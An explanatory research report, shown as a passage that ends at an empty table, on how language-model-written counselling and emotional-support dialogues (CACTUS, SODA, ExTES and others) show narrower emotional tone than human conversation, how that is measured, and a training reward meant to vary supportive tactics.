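# Narrowed emotional tone in conversations written by language models for use as training data

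## Why models write emotional conversations, and how their tone is measured

A synthetic dialogue is a conversation in which a language model wrote at least one side. Developers produce large numbers of these to train and test other models. Many imitate intimate talk, in which a person in distress describes a problem and someone responds. Several research groups have compared synthetic conversations with human ones and reported a narrower range of emotion in the synthetic ones. The worry is that a model trained on them will learn the same narrow range.

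Papers in this field call the distressed person a client, a patient or a seeker. This report uses "help-seeker" for all three, and "supporter" for counsellors, therapists and trained laypeople.

### Why real conversations are scarce

Clients expect what they tell a counsellor to stay private. *Cactus* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a large synthetic counselling dataset of the same name, attributes the absence of public counselling data mainly to the risk that a reader could identify the client. Deleting names doesn't remove that risk when the story itself points to one person. Consent is another obstacle, since a client who agreed to therapy has not necessarily agreed to publication. *Interactive Agents* (Qiu and Lan, 2024) describes collecting real sessions as slow, costly and hard to scale, and checks its synthetic conversations against a collection of 550 real ones.

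*From Pattern Recognizers to Personalized Companions*, a survey by Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), lists 31 mental-health dialogue datasets, of which 21 are synthetic. Only three are labelled "real-world". Two of these consist of single questions with single answers, and the third has 951 conversations averaging six turns. Of the other seven datasets, four were written by crowdworkers and three are partly real.

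Privacy also creates some of the demand for model-written conversations. Lee and colleagues point out that a clinic using a commercial chatbot sends its clients' words to another company. Running an open model on the clinic's own computers avoids this, but that model needs training data.

Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Destination, Wrong Journey*, name three uses for synthetic counselling conversations. Developers train support models on them, counselling teachers give students a simulated patient to practise on, and researchers test support models against simulated help-seekers. Hu and colleagues say that simulated patients let trainees rehearse interviews and crises repeatedly without risk to anyone. A narrow emotional range would harm each use differently. For example, a student who has only met cooperative patients is badly prepared for a hostile one, and a support model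 can score well on a test that never includes an annoyed help-seeker.

### From seed to trained model

CACTUS illustrates the usual procedure, in which each conversation starts from a seed. Its seeds are entries in PatternReframe, a crowdsourced collection of 9,688 negative thoughts. Every thought comes with a persona (a short profile of an invented person), the type of distorted reasoning involved, and healthier ways of putting the same thought. A language model expands the entry into an intake form with the client's name, age and reason for seeking help. Lee and colleagues also give each client a positive, neutral or negative attitude, because their model-written clients had been unrealistically agreeable, with replies such as "I am willing to try it."

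To prepare the supporter's side, a model also picks three techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured treatment in which people examine and revise unhelpful thoughts. It then drafts a plan that leads from the negative thought in the seed to the healthier one. OpenAI's GPT-4o receives all this in its prompt and writes the conversation.

Lee and colleagues then threw out conversations with a faulty format or too few turns, had a model score the rest on six items from a rating scale for CBT therapists, and discarded any with an average below 5 out of 6. That left 31,577 conversations, or 86.3% of the original output. The scale rates the therapist's technique, and a conversation loses no points if its client comes round in the same way as every other client, so a filter like this cannot add emotional variety. It may well remove some, because a client who stays angry gives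 the therapist fewer chances to look skilful.

The last step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model further to reproduce example responses. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned open models from Meta's Llama family on CACTUS, and the resulting models scored higher than models trained on other counselling datasets. In the main test, however, language models played the clients and a language model assigned the scores, though psychological experts also gave ratings.

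Other teams follow the same steps but change the source material or the model. Some start from single questions and answers on a website and have a model expand them into conversations, while others start from written case reports. *Steering the Compass* (2026), a later CBT project, used one of Google's Gemini models as its generator model (the model that writes the synthetic dialogue), but took its seeds from PatternReframe, as CACTUS had. So two datasets can start from the same invented people's problems even when different teams made them with different generator models.

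### One model writing both sides, or two models talking

In CACTUS, a single model writes the whole conversation in one pass, an approach researchers call script mode. Developers can instead prompt two models, one with the help-seeker's profile and one with the supporter's instructions, and let them take turns.

Qiu and Lan used two agents to generate their dataset, SimPsyDial. Four professional counsellors turned posts from a Chinese psychology website into role cards, each with nine items, including personality, resistance and chief complaint. One copy of GPT-4 played the help-seeker on the card and another played the supporter. The help-seeker always opened with "Hello", and the exchange ran until the supporter closed it or it reached 50 turns. The program rejected any supporter reply longer than 200 Chinese characters or containing a numbered list. The 1,000 finished conversations average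 13 turns, against about 40 in the collection of real conversations. Qiu and Lan had tried four other models in these roles, but all rambled or stopped too soon.

Lee and colleagues compared the two modes and chose script mode because they found the scripted conversations more natural. *DiaCBT* (2025), another CBT dataset, also used script mode because of their result.

But how natural a conversation sounds is a weak guide to how realistic it is, as Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024) showed in *Is this the real life?*. They gave invented characters private goals in 90 social scenarios, such as the sale of an old chair, and ran 450 simulations for each model in each of three modes. In script mode, one model saw every character's private information and wrote all the lines. In agent mode, each model saw only its own character's information. In an intermediate mode, separate agents could see each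 other's goals. Human raters found the scripts more natural, and scripted characters achieved their goals significantly more often than separate agents did. In the bargaining scenes, the scripted buyer and seller always reached a deal, whereas separate agents tended to leave when a deal looked unlikely. When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the scripts and had it play one character at a time, it improved only a little.

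Something similar can happen to emotion in a counselling script. The model that writes the help-seeker's despair already has the consoling thought in its prompt, an advantage no real counsellor has. Gong and colleagues warn that in such conversations relief may seem to follow from the supporter's words when one model planned both. Using separate agents for the two roles removes that problem but doesn't guarantee variety, since the same model with the same habits often plays both parts, as it does in SimPsyDial.

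### Register, validation and the loss of variety

Emotional register is the mix of feelings that speakers express, how intense those feelings are, and how each speaker responds to them. Each of these can narrow independently. A set of help-seekers might be anxious and self-doubting but never jealous or bored. They might express many feelings, but all with the same moderate intensity. Or they might vary a great deal while every supporter responds with the same warmth.

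That warmth often takes the form of validation, which means telling someone that their feelings are understandable or justified. In *I Understand How You Feel*, Pang, Fu and colleagues (2026) give the example "It makes sense that you feel frustrated" and trace the idea to the psychologist Marsha Linehan's work on psychotherapy. They cite evidence that validating statements can lower pain in chronic-pain patients and help young people stay in treatment. But they object that language models may validate too early, too often, or without good grounds.

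Pang and colleagues tested this by asking models whether each of 200 English and Japanese utterances should be followed by a validating reply. Half the utterances were labelled as calling for one. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, recommended validation almost every time. It caught 97% of the utterances that carried the label, but only half of its recommendations were correct, which is no better than guessing. GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, behaved in much the same way when prompted to reason step by step, but not with a plain prompt. Some of these errors are debatable, because human judges agreed with the labels only 72% of the time. A narrow register also involves more than a tendency to over-validate. Gong and colleagues, for instance, found narrowing on the help-seeker's side too, in an excess of self-doubt, fear and anxiety.

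Homogenization here means a loss of variety relative to human conversation. It can occur within one dialogue, when a supporter does the same thing turn after turn, or across a dataset, when thousands of conversations follow the same emotional course. It can also occur across models, when systems from different companies write alike, in which case mixing generator models helps little. Qiu and Lan sorted the complaints in SimPsyDial into 60 topics and found nearly as even a spread as in real counselling, but conversations on varied topics can still share one tone.

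Mode collapse is a single model's tendency to give a few typical outputs when many are possible. It differs from model collapse, in which models lose rare content, and then quality, as developers repeatedly train them on model output.

### Three ways to measure tone

Ratings of quality do not measure variety. *Feel the Difference?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the model-written therapy conversations in CACTUS had scored well on helpfulness and empathy, while other researchers doubted that such conversations had the emotional richness of real sessions. Both can be true, because a set of conversations can be individually good but too much alike. Researchers have mostly measured tone with word lexicons, emotion labels, or labels for each turn's function in the conversation.

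An emotion lexicon is a long list of words that people have rated, usually for valence (unpleasant to pleasant), arousal (calm to excited) and dominance (powerless to in control). "Furious" and "hopeless" are both unpleasant, but "furious" scores much higher on arousal. A program averages the ratings of the words in each turn and plots these averages over the conversation. The method takes little computation and anyone can repeat it, but it is crude because a simple word count scores "happy" as pleasant even in "not happy".

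To measure tone with emotion labels, a person or a model assigns each turn a feeling such as fear, gratitude or self-doubt. Gong and colleagues use 38 labels and convert each into a distress score, which gives each conversation a trajectory, the course of the help-seeker's distress from start to finish. They labelled turns with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and checked it by having two other companies' models label the same 705 help-seeker turns. Agreement between pairs of models ranged from 0.62 to 0.68, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is respectable, but the models could all miss something a human reader would notice.

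Some labelling schemes record what a turn does rather than the feeling it conveys. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes ten empathy tactics: emotional expression, empowerment, validation, information, paraphrasing, reappraisal (helping someone see the matter differently), self-disclosure, advice, assistance and questioning. An older scheme, with eight support strategies, comes from ESConv, a collection of 1,300 text chats between help-seekers and crowdworkers trained to support them. The two schemes only partly match. For example, ESConv has separate labels for restating facts and reflecting feelings, while the 2026 paper counts both as paraphrasing.

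An invented exchange shows why moves need their own labels. A woman writes that her sister has not spoken to her since their father's funeral. The supporter answers, "Months of silence from your sister, on top of losing your dad. Of course you're hurting. You could send her a short note." The woman replies that she has already sent two letters and is now more angry than sad. The supporter writes, "So both letters went unanswered, and anger is a completely natural reaction to that. Perhaps a relative could speak to her for you."

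Both replies paraphrase, then validate, then advise, even though they share hardly any wording and the second responds to what the woman has just said. A friend might instead have asked what was in the letters or admitted to a similar feud.

In *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of repetition in conversations between real users and three older models, GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and Llama 2. A tactic the models used in one turn reappeared in their next turn with a probability of 0.50 to 0.56, compared with 0.27 for human supporters in a separate set of 50 conversations. Counts of shared word pairs also showed more repetition by the models, but a standard measure of similarity in meaning gave consecutive turns a score of about 0.86 whether people or models had written them. A study that relies on that measure alone could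 therefore miss repeated tactics.

Research on synthetic emotional conversation has to establish whether these conversations are narrower in register than human ones. If they are, it also has to establish whether the narrowness lies in the feelings expressed, their intensity, the supporter's responses, or how distress changes over time, and whether a model trained on the conversations inherits it.

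Whether synthetic conversations are narrower in tone than human ones depends a good deal on which humans they are compared with. Gueorguieva and colleagues found self-disclosure in 17% of replies by hired writers with a background in psychology, and in 68% of well-liked replies by ordinary Reddit users. Gong and colleagues point out that professional norms discourage counsellors from talking about themselves. A synthetic therapist who never does so may therefore look narrow compared with ESConv's crowdworkers but ordinary compared with a clinician. Whether models trained on synthetic conversations inherit a narrower tone is harder to establish, because it takes a training experiment, and most studies that describe synthetic data don't include one.

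## Two early synthetic datasets: SODA and ExTES

The strongest early evidence that synthetic dialogue need not be emotionally narrow comes from SODA, a dataset of 1.5 million everyday conversations written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Kim, Hessel and colleagues (2022), in *SODA*, compared its emotions with those in two human-written datasets and found SODA's more evenly spread. ExTES, released a year later, contains 11,177 emotional-support conversations written by ChatGPT, which human raters scored about as highly as the examples the dataset was built from. Both results are dated, since the models are several generations old, and neither shows as much about emotional variety as it first seems to.

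### From a commonsense triple to a conversation

Kim and colleagues started from Atomic10x, a large collection of commonsense knowledge about social situations. Each entry is a triple of an event, something connected with it, and the relation between them. One triple links the event "PersonX takes on a lot of work" to "pressured", with a relation that identifies "pressured" as the person's emotional reaction. Other relations cover what the person wanted, needed or intended, what happened to them next, and what kind of person they are.

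A template turned the triple into plain sentences with an invented name: "Yamir takes on a lot of work. Now Yamir feels pressured." GPT-3.5 expanded these into a story of two or three sentences, in which Yamir is a high-school student who signs up for too many activities and keeps agreeing to do favours for friends. When a triple mentioned only one person, GPT-3.5 also added someone to talk to, here Lily. It then wrote the whole conversation in one pass, as in script mode.

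Kim and colleagues kept 68.9% of the 2.2 million conversations this produced. Most of the rest had formatting faults, too few or too many turns, more than two speakers, or a speaker who wasn't human. Safety filters removed a smaller number, including 4.3% that a classifier had flagged as needing intervention, usually because they involved crimes or emergencies. This filter is sensible for a public dataset, but it may have removed some of the most intense emotion, since people in emergencies are often terrified or furious.

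### The comparison of emotion labels

Kim and colleagues compared emotions by running a classifier with 27 emotion labels on 10,000 utterances from SODA and from each of two widely used human-written datasets, DailyDialog and BlendedSkillTalk. The first six rows below give some of the results, and the last two are sums over the full list.

| Share of utterances | DailyDialog | BlendedSkillTalk | SODA |
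|---|---|---|---|
| Admiration | 20.4% | 13.2% | 11.2% |
| Gratitude | 18.8% | 0.7% | 7.4% |
| Curiosity | 12.9% | 17.9% | 12.9% |
| Sadness | 1.8% | 8.5% | 3.8% |
| Fear | 1.8% | 4.3% | 1.8% |
| Anger | 1.0% | 1.7% | 1.8% |
| Each dataset's four commonest emotions | 63.0% | 44.8% | 41.8% |
| All eleven unpleasant emotions | 12.5% | 30.8% | 23.5% |

SODA is less skewed than DailyDialog, where four emotions account for almost two thirds of the utterances, but only three percentage points less skewed than BlendedSkillTalk. BlendedSkillTalk also contains more unpleasant emotion, with more than twice as much sadness and fear as SODA. A dataset can therefore have an even spread of emotion labels and still be fairly pleasant in tone, so the comparison with BlendedSkillTalk offers little reassurance to anyone worried that synthetic dialogue is too pleasant.

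The sampled SODA utterances all came from conversations that began with an emotional-reaction triple, and such conversations make up only about a quarter of the dataset. Kim and colleagues also picked emotional material from the other two datasets, so the comparison is fair, but it doesn't describe SODA as a whole.

The human conversations compared with SODA were also made up. Kim and colleagues class DailyDialog and BlendedSkillTalk with "human-authored artificial conversation datasets", and crowdworkers wrote much of the human dialogue available to researchers at the time. Nearly 40% of the DailyDialog utterances express admiration or gratitude, which seems high for ordinary life. Kim and colleagues showed that SODA had a more balanced mix of emotion labels than these two datasets, which is a weaker claim than that it was more balanced than real human conversation.

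### Where the variety came from

SODA's emotional variety most likely comes from the first step, the choice of triple. About 385,000 of its conversations were based on 1,700 different descriptions of emotional reactions, such as "ashamed", "motivated" and "irritated". The prompts for these conversations already contained a feeling, so GPT-3.5 didn't have to generate one.

To test what happens without the triples, Kim and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write 100 conversations from a prompt that said only that two people were having a long, in-depth talk. Human judges found these conversations less specific and less interesting than SODA's, though not significantly less natural in their flow. The conversations scored 63.1 on a standard measure of vocabulary variety, below SODA's 68.0 but about the same as the 63.0 for DailyDialog, a human-written dataset.

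The test covered words and the judges' preferences. It is reasonable to infer that the triples also widened the emotional range, but Kim and colleagues don't report emotion labels for the 100 conversations, so this is unconfirmed. If the triples did widen it, the variety required a long list of different starting points but not human writers, since a language model had generated Atomic10x.

### What a count of labels leaves out

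Counting emotion labels one utterance at a time discards their order, so the totals can't show whether every conversation makes the same shift from negative to positive emotion. If every conversation in a dataset moved from fear to sadness to curiosity to gratitude, each emotion might account for a quarter of the utterances. The totals would be the same if the four emotions came in every possible order, or if a quarter of the conversations stayed with each emotion throughout.

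It also discards intensity, since mild irritation and rage can both be labeled "anger". And the classifier missed at least one emotion, finding no grief in 30,000 utterances.

Yamir's conversation, one of the few that Kim and colleagues print in full, shows why order matters. Yamir starts out overwhelmed, as the triple required. Lily advises her to say no more often, and Yamir agrees and ends by thanking Lily for putting things into perspective. In another printed example, an athlete called Madeleine worries about her slow progress, her coach tells her not to worry, and she thanks the coach for the talk. A few examples can't show what 1.5 million conversations are like, but a dataset's conversations could start from 1,700 different emotions and usually end the same way, and its label counts might not reveal the problem.

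Later researchers have measured the course of conversations directly. *Empath* (2026), a study of crisis counselling, describes a method that rescales every distress trajectory to 20 points and calculates the average distance between pairs of curves. A high average means that the conversations follow different courses. Gong and colleagues used a measure of this kind on ten counselling corpora and found that trajectories in all ten were significantly less varied than in ESConv, with scores of 0.58 to 1.01 against ESConv's 1.08. SODA and ExTES are not among the ten, so this result does not show whether either has the same problem.

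Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie (2024) looked for mistakes in SODA in *Soda-Eval*, the main later check of the dataset. They read 100 dialogues and found nothing wrong with 71% of the responses. The faults were mostly contradictions and lapses of common sense, and the language was almost always fluent. They then had GPT-4 look for faults in 10,000 dialogues. GPT-4 put 6.5% of responses in the category closest to emotional tone, which covers responses that lack a behaviour or emotion the situation calls for. Most of these were vague replies such as "ok" or "sure".

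Mendonça and colleagues also doubt that a model writing both sides in one pass realistically portrays two people talking. They expect a real person to point out a glaring contradiction, whereas the speakers in SODA may ignore it. They didn't count how often this occurs. If they are right, SODA has too few small confrontations in which one speaker points out the other's mistake, and counting emotions per utterance would be a poor way to detect this.

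### ExTES: 87 examples become 11,177

The second dataset, ExTES, covers emotional support. Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Building Emotional Support Chatbots in the Era of LLMs*, assembled 87 seed dialogues from ESConv, other collections of online support, and web pages, and corrected them by hand. The seeds covered 36 scenarios, from divorce to the death of a pet, with at least two examples of each. ChatGPT received one seed dialogue, a scenario and a list of support strategies, and wrote a new conversation between a user and an assistant, labelling the strategy behind the assistant's turns.

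The first round produced about 1,000 dialogues. Zheng and colleagues then replaced the original seeds with these and repeated the process until they had 11,177. So around nine tenths of ExTES imitates conversations that ChatGPT had already written. Nobody retrained the model between rounds, so this differs from model collapse, but any pattern in the first thousand dialogues could carry over through the prompts to the next ten thousand. People reviewed the output of every round. They changed fewer than 10% of the conversations, typically to fix the format or a strategy label, and discarded those that needed heavy revision.

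The range of subjects in ExTES, as in SODA, came from outside the model. Sixteen of the 36 scenarios have exactly 202 dialogues each, which looks like a quota. As with the 60 topics in SimPsyDial, though, dialogues can cover many subjects and still be similar in tone.

### Ratings of quality, and what they reward

Zheng and colleagues recruited 50 college students to rate 100 ExTES dialogues and 50 seed dialogues on a scale from 0 to 3. The seed dialogues came from humans, and the researchers had tidied them up before the students rated them. ExTES scored higher on helpfulness (2.61 versus 2.48), coherence (2.45 versus 2.38), and how fully the help-seeker described the problem (2.53 versus 2.39). The seed dialogues scored higher on the supporter's understanding (2.64 versus 2.52) and consistency (2.75 versus 2.67). The differences are small, and the paper gives no significance tests for them,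 so the students seem to have found the two sets about equally good.

The students judged each conversation separately, so their scores don't measure variety. The helpfulness rating reflected how much the supporter had relieved the help-seeker's distress and, like the filter used for CACTUS, may even favour similar conversations.

The dialogue that Zheng and colleagues print as an example of effective support is typical. A user is fed up with a roommate who leaves the kitchen in a mess. The assistant sympathizes and proposes house rules. The user calls this a good idea and thanks the assistant in each of their last three turns.

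Zheng and colleagues ran an automatic toxicity detector for another purpose, but its scores give a hint about anger. On a scale from 0 to 1, ExTES averaged 0.050, compared with 0.076 for ESConv. ExTES also scored lower for profanity, though slightly higher for insults. The researchers consider the low scores a strength, but add that lowering them further might make the conversations worse, because people who need support sometimes say hateful or aggressive things.

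### More strategies, and a later test of variety

Zheng and colleagues present their 16 strategies as richer than ESConv's eight. Part of the increase comes from finer labelling, because stress management, suggesting options and promoting self-care would all count as suggestions in ESConv. Three strategies (validation, affirmation and reflective statements) account for just over half of the labelled turns, while requests for clarification make up 2.9%. The order of strategies varies a good deal, and the most common sequence of three (validation, reflection, validation) makes up less than 2% of all three-strategy sequences.

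ExTES has no label for self-disclosure, as when a supporter mentions having been through a similar breakup. Ye, Xiang and colleagues (2024) report in *SweetieChat* that human supporters use this strategy in 9.3% of their turns in ESConv.

Ye and colleagues also tested ExTES for variety. They compared the wording of pairs of dialogues, giving more weight to distinctive words than to common ones, and concluded that ExTES had "minimal diversity". They attribute this to prompting a model for whole conversations, which makes the variety of the output depend heavily on the prompts. They were introducing a rival dataset, ServeForEmo, and they report the result only in a chart without exact figures. The test also measured variety in vocabulary, so it doesn't show whether the dialogues were narrow in emotional tone.

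Ye and colleagues created ServeForEmo using separate models for the help-seeker and the supporter, with a third model to choose the supporter's strategy. By their measure, the dialogues were more varied in wording than even ESConv's, but the supporters offered reassurance more often. Affirmation and reassurance made up 25.3% of supporter turns, compared with 15.4% in ESConv, while self-disclosure made up 4.9%, down from 9.3%.

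## The standard sequence in model-written empathy

The seeds for SODA and ExTES supplied the subjects of the conversations and, in SODA's case, many of the feelings, but the generator model wrote the supporter's replies. A seed may specify that someone is ashamed or that their dog has died, but it usually doesn't specify how a supporter should respond, so the model produces its default kind of reply. If that default is strong, thousands of help-seekers with different problems get the same kind of reply, and any model trained on the data will learn from all of them.

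In April 2026, Gueorguieva and colleagues reported that most replies from six models to real people in distress followed one sequence. The replies restated the person's situation, told them that their feelings made sense, and then gave advice and information. These replies were not written as training data, so the result may not apply to synthetic dialogue. It is more likely to apply to CACTUS, because GPT-4o was one of the six models and also wrote that dataset, though the therapy plan in its prompt may have changed the order of its moves.

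### Two studies of single replies

Study 1 used 101 Reddit posts about relationships, family and friends, work or school, travel, and mental health. Gueorguieva and colleagues hired 27 freelancers with degrees in psychology or a related field, who wrote 290 replies. GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 wrote 101 each. Annotators marked the phrases in each reply that matched each of the ten empathy tactics.

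For Study 2, the researchers took 1,000 Reddit posts and used the top-voted comment of at least 100 words under each as the human sample. The models were newer versions from the same three families: GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B. Because there were too many replies to annotate by hand, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 tagged them. On the Study 1 replies, its tags matched the human ones moderately well, with an average score of 0.70 out of 1, but only 0.59 for validation.

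The tactics are easy to confuse. "I'm so sorry" counts as emotional expression because it reports the supporter's own reaction. "You must be terrified" is paraphrasing because it describes the other person's state. "That makes sense" is validation, "you've got this" is empowerment, and "it wasn't your fault" is reappraisal. One sentence often contains two tactics. In "It's understandable that you're angry", the first half validates and the second half paraphrases.

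### The pattern, letter by letter

Gueorguieva and colleagues gave each tactic a letter, which turns a reply into a short string. If a tactic occurred several times in a row, they counted it once. They then looked for a regular expression, a formula programmers use to describe a whole family of strings, that would fit as many replies as possible. The short version is `X?[PV]+[XE]?[AIP]+`, and it has four parts:

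- `X?` is an optional emotional expression. The question mark means "once or not at all".
- `[PV]+` is any run of paraphrasing and validation, in either order. The plus sign means "at least one".
- `[XE]?` is an optional emotional expression or a piece of empowerment.
- `[AIP]+` is any run of advice, information and paraphrasing.

A match has to start at the beginning of the reply but can stop before the end. Suppose a man writes that he has failed a law exam for the second time, and gets this invented reply:

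| Phrase | Tactic | Part of the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| I'm so sorry. | Emotional expression (X) | `X?` |
| You gave up your evenings for a year and missed the pass mark by two points. | Paraphrasing (P) | `[PV]+` |
| Anyone would be crushed by that. | Validation (V) | `[PV]+` |
| You're clearly a determined person. | Empowerment (E) | `[XE]?` |
| You could ask for a breakdown of your marks, | Advice (A) | `[AIP]+` |
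| since most exam boards provide one. | Information (I) | `[AIP]+` |

The pattern covers the whole string, XPVEAI. If the reply continued with "You're not alone in this", which counts as validation, the short pattern would cover six of the seven tactics. A longer version of the template covers such endings by adding a run of validation, emotional expression, empowerment or reappraisal, then another run of advice, information and paraphrasing, and then repeating both.

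Suppose someone had answered, "I failed mine twice and cried in the car park both times. Which paper was it?" That reply is self-disclosure followed by a question, so it doesn't match the first letter of the sequence, and neither does any reply that opens with advice.

The short pattern is less strict than it looks because paraphrasing counts as both its second part and its last. "It's understandable that you're angry" matches it without offering any advice. A match therefore shows little more than how a reply begins, and the longer template is better evidence of a fixed sequence.

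| Writer | Replies that fit the short pattern | Replies that fit the longer template | Average portion of those replies the longer template covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: hired writers | 61.0% | 40.3% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 88.1% | 83.2% | 84.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 92.1% | 85.1% | 89.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 91.1% | 90.1% | 92.1% |
| Study 2: Reddit users | 11.7% | 6.4% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4o | 71.9% | 68.9% | 87.7% |
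| Llama 3.3 | 87.9% | 82.9% | 91.3% |
| Qwen3 | 61.9% | 59.9% | 81.1% |

Gueorguieva and colleagues found the patterns by reading the Study 1 replies and running a search program on them, so the patterns should fit those replies well. Study 2 is a fairer test because it applied the same patterns to new posts, new writers and new models. The longer template still fitted 60% to 83% of the models' replies, compared with 83% to 90% in Study 1. Claude's tagging errors may explain some of the drop, because one wrong letter near the start can break a match.

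The sequence appears even in a published reply to someone whose rage at losing a video game had led to self-harm. GPT-4 Turbo said it was sorry to hear this, restated the problem, called it understandable to feel passionate about something enjoyable, and offered six numbered suggestions, including time limits and deep breathing. Near the end, it told the writer that they were not alone. The longer template covers 81% of the reply.

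### How different the human replies were

A single model reply used about as many different tactics as a person's. In Study 1 the hired writers averaged 5.5 tactics per reply and the models between 5.1 and 5.5. In Study 2 the Reddit users averaged 4.3 and the models between 4.6 and 5.5. The loss of variety appears only across many replies. In Study 1 all three models paraphrased in at least 97% of replies, validated in at least 90% and gave advice in at least 89%. They rarely or never offered personal help, and they asked questions in at most 11% of replies.

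The hired writers favored the same tactics as the models. They paraphrased in 91% of replies and gave advice in 89%, and the ten tactics ranked in nearly the same order of popularity for them as for each model, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. The models seem to use a common human way of replying almost every time. Gueorguieva and colleagues acknowledge that a few of the hired writers may have used AI, which would make the human replies look more like the models' than they should.

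Most of the Reddit users disclosed something about themselves, which few of the hired writers and none of the Study 1 models did. They also paraphrased, validated and advised less. The two human groups' use of tactics correlated at only 0.37, while each model's correlated at 0.85 or more with its successor's. The short pattern predicted Qwen3's writing no better than the hired writers', but the longer template fitted Qwen3's considerably better.

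A model talking to a real person has good reason to avoid self-disclosure, because any experience it claimed would be false. That reason doesn't apply to synthetic dialogue, where the supporter can be an invented friend who has been through a divorce. A model that still avoids self-disclosure when writing such dialogue leaves out something people often do when they support each other.

The instructions also differed. Gueorguieva and colleagues asked the hired writers to reply as a close friend would, at any length, but told the models to be a "peer supporter" and write 100 to 150 words. Reddit users had no instructions, and their comments entered the sample based on other users' votes. A narrow length limit leaves less room for variety, and GPT-4o's replies were all around 179 words, while Reddit comments ranged widely around a similar average. But length can't be the whole explanation. GPT-4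 Turbo overshot its limit so often that its replies averaged 234 words, the same as the hired writers', yet its replies still fitted the longer template twice as often as theirs.

The list of tactics may also leave out some human variety. The annotators had noticed thanks for sharing, pet names such as "honey" and "bro", prayers, and remarks such as "same for me right now", but the researchers dropped these categories because they were rare. A narrow dataset would be expected to lose rare tactics first, and a study that leaves them out can't detect the loss.

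### The preference for model-written empathy

Readers tend to like these replies. Gueorguieva and colleagues had 500 people rate the Study 1 replies for empathy on a five-point scale without knowing who had written them. The hired writers averaged 3.71 and the three models between 4.14 and 4.20. The researchers cite similar results from two reviews, one in which all 19 comparisons favoured AI and another in which 13 of 15 studies did. They also cite evidence that people rate a reply as less empathic when told that an AI wrote it.

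*Empathy on Demand* (2026) found the same preference in replies to people who had suffered verbal harassment. Its 431 participants gave model-written replies an average of 4.95 for taking the person's perspective, compared with 4.23 for human experts and 4.11 for non-experts. The models' replies also suggested more diverse ways of coping than the human ones. A model can recommend many different things and still follow the standard sequence, because Gueorguieva and colleagues' scheme gives every suggestion the same letter.

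Adding more of a quality that people like does not necessarily improve a reply. *What Makes an LLM Response Read as Empathic?* scored five models on four qualities and found them weakest at emotional reflection, which means explicitly acknowledging and mirroring feelings. To increase it, the researchers used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the preferred kind more likely. The automatic scores rose, which on their own would have looked like progress, but human raters showed no reliable preference for the new replies over the old ones.

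### Repetition from one turn to the next

A sequence that suits a single reply may become repetitive over a conversation. Zhan and colleagues found that models reused a tactic in the next turn about twice as often as human supporters did (0.50 to 0.56, compared with 0.27). The model figures, also published in April 2026, come from 322 emotional-support conversations with real users. Most were from public logs of ChatGPT conversations, and 69 were from SENSE-7, a collection whose users rated the experience afterwards. Zhan and colleagues used a small Llama model, fine-tuned for the purpose, to tag the tactics in each sentence.

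The models in these conversations were GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and Llama 2, all from 2023, so the figures can't show how much current systems repeat themselves. They are still relevant to the older synthetic datasets SODA, ExTES and SimPsyDial, which were written by models of that generation.

The human figure has weaknesses as well. It comes from 50 conversations in a pilot study described in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025). The participants, recruited from an online panel, spent four minutes at a time supporting a partner with a problem at work. Zhan and colleagues call these human–human conversations, but a language model may have played the troubled partner, as it did in a later experiment on the same platform, reported in *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026). The supporters were human in either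 case, but they were laypeople with little time, and the way they varied their replies isn't a standard of good practice.

Their turns were also short, averaging 21 words and two tactics, whereas two small models that Zhan and colleagues tested later averaged more than 70 words and about four and a half tactics. Longer turns repeat more tactics by chance. If each turn drew at random from the ten tactics, a given tactic would recur 20% of the time in turns with two tactics and 45% of the time in turns with four and a half. Length alone could therefore explain much of the gap between 0.27 and 0.50.

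Zhan and colleagues compared how often a tactic appeared after a turn that had included it with how often it appeared after a turn that had not. The difference was small for human supporters but large for models. Random choice would have produced no difference, regardless of turn length. The models repeatedly used the same tactics, above all advice, which appeared in 64% to 89% of their turns, and information, which appeared in 63% to 80%. They asked questions in 25% to 34% of turns, compared with 42% for the human supporters.

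### A training reward for variety

If repetition comes from habit, training might reduce it. Zhan and colleagues tested this on two small Qwen3 models, with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, using a reinforcement learning method they call MINT (Multi-turn Inter-tactic Novelty Training). The model reads a conversation and writes eight candidate replies, a program scores them, and training makes replies like the higher-scoring ones more likely.

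Each score combines quality with novelty. For quality, Zhan and colleagues used an existing model that other researchers had trained on more than 36,000 pairs of counselling replies to predict which of two is better. For novelty, they compared the mix of tactics in the candidate with the mix in the supporter's previous turn. Write pₜ(k) for the share of tactic k in the candidate and pₜ₋₁(k) for its share in the turn before. Novelty is then the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another:

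D = Σₖ pₜ(k) · log [ pₜ(k) / pₜ₋₁(k) ]

The sum runs over the ten tactics. To avoid dividing by zero, every tactic gets an extra count of 0.1, and D cannot exceed 5.

If the previous turn has three sentences, one each of validation, paraphrasing and advice, each of these tactics has a share of 1.1/4 = 0.275 after the adjustment, and each of the other seven has 0.1/4 = 0.025. A candidate with the same three tactics scores D = 0. Using natural logarithms, D is about 0.60 if the candidate replaces the advice with a question, and about 1.80 if it replaces all three tactics with new ones.

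The program rescales quality and novelty to run from 0 to 1 among the eight candidates, so that neither swamps the other, and adds them up:

reward = L × (quality + novelty)

L is a length penalty, equal to 1 for replies of up to 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) and smaller for longer ones. A candidate that names its own tactics also loses points. Quality stays in the sum, so a bad reply gains little from being new.

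Zhan and colleagues tested the trained models on the 50 pilot conversations, with another language model as the judge of empathy. These are some of the results for the larger model:

| Supporter | Words per turn | Empathy (1–5) | Tactics per turn | Probability that a tactic recurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
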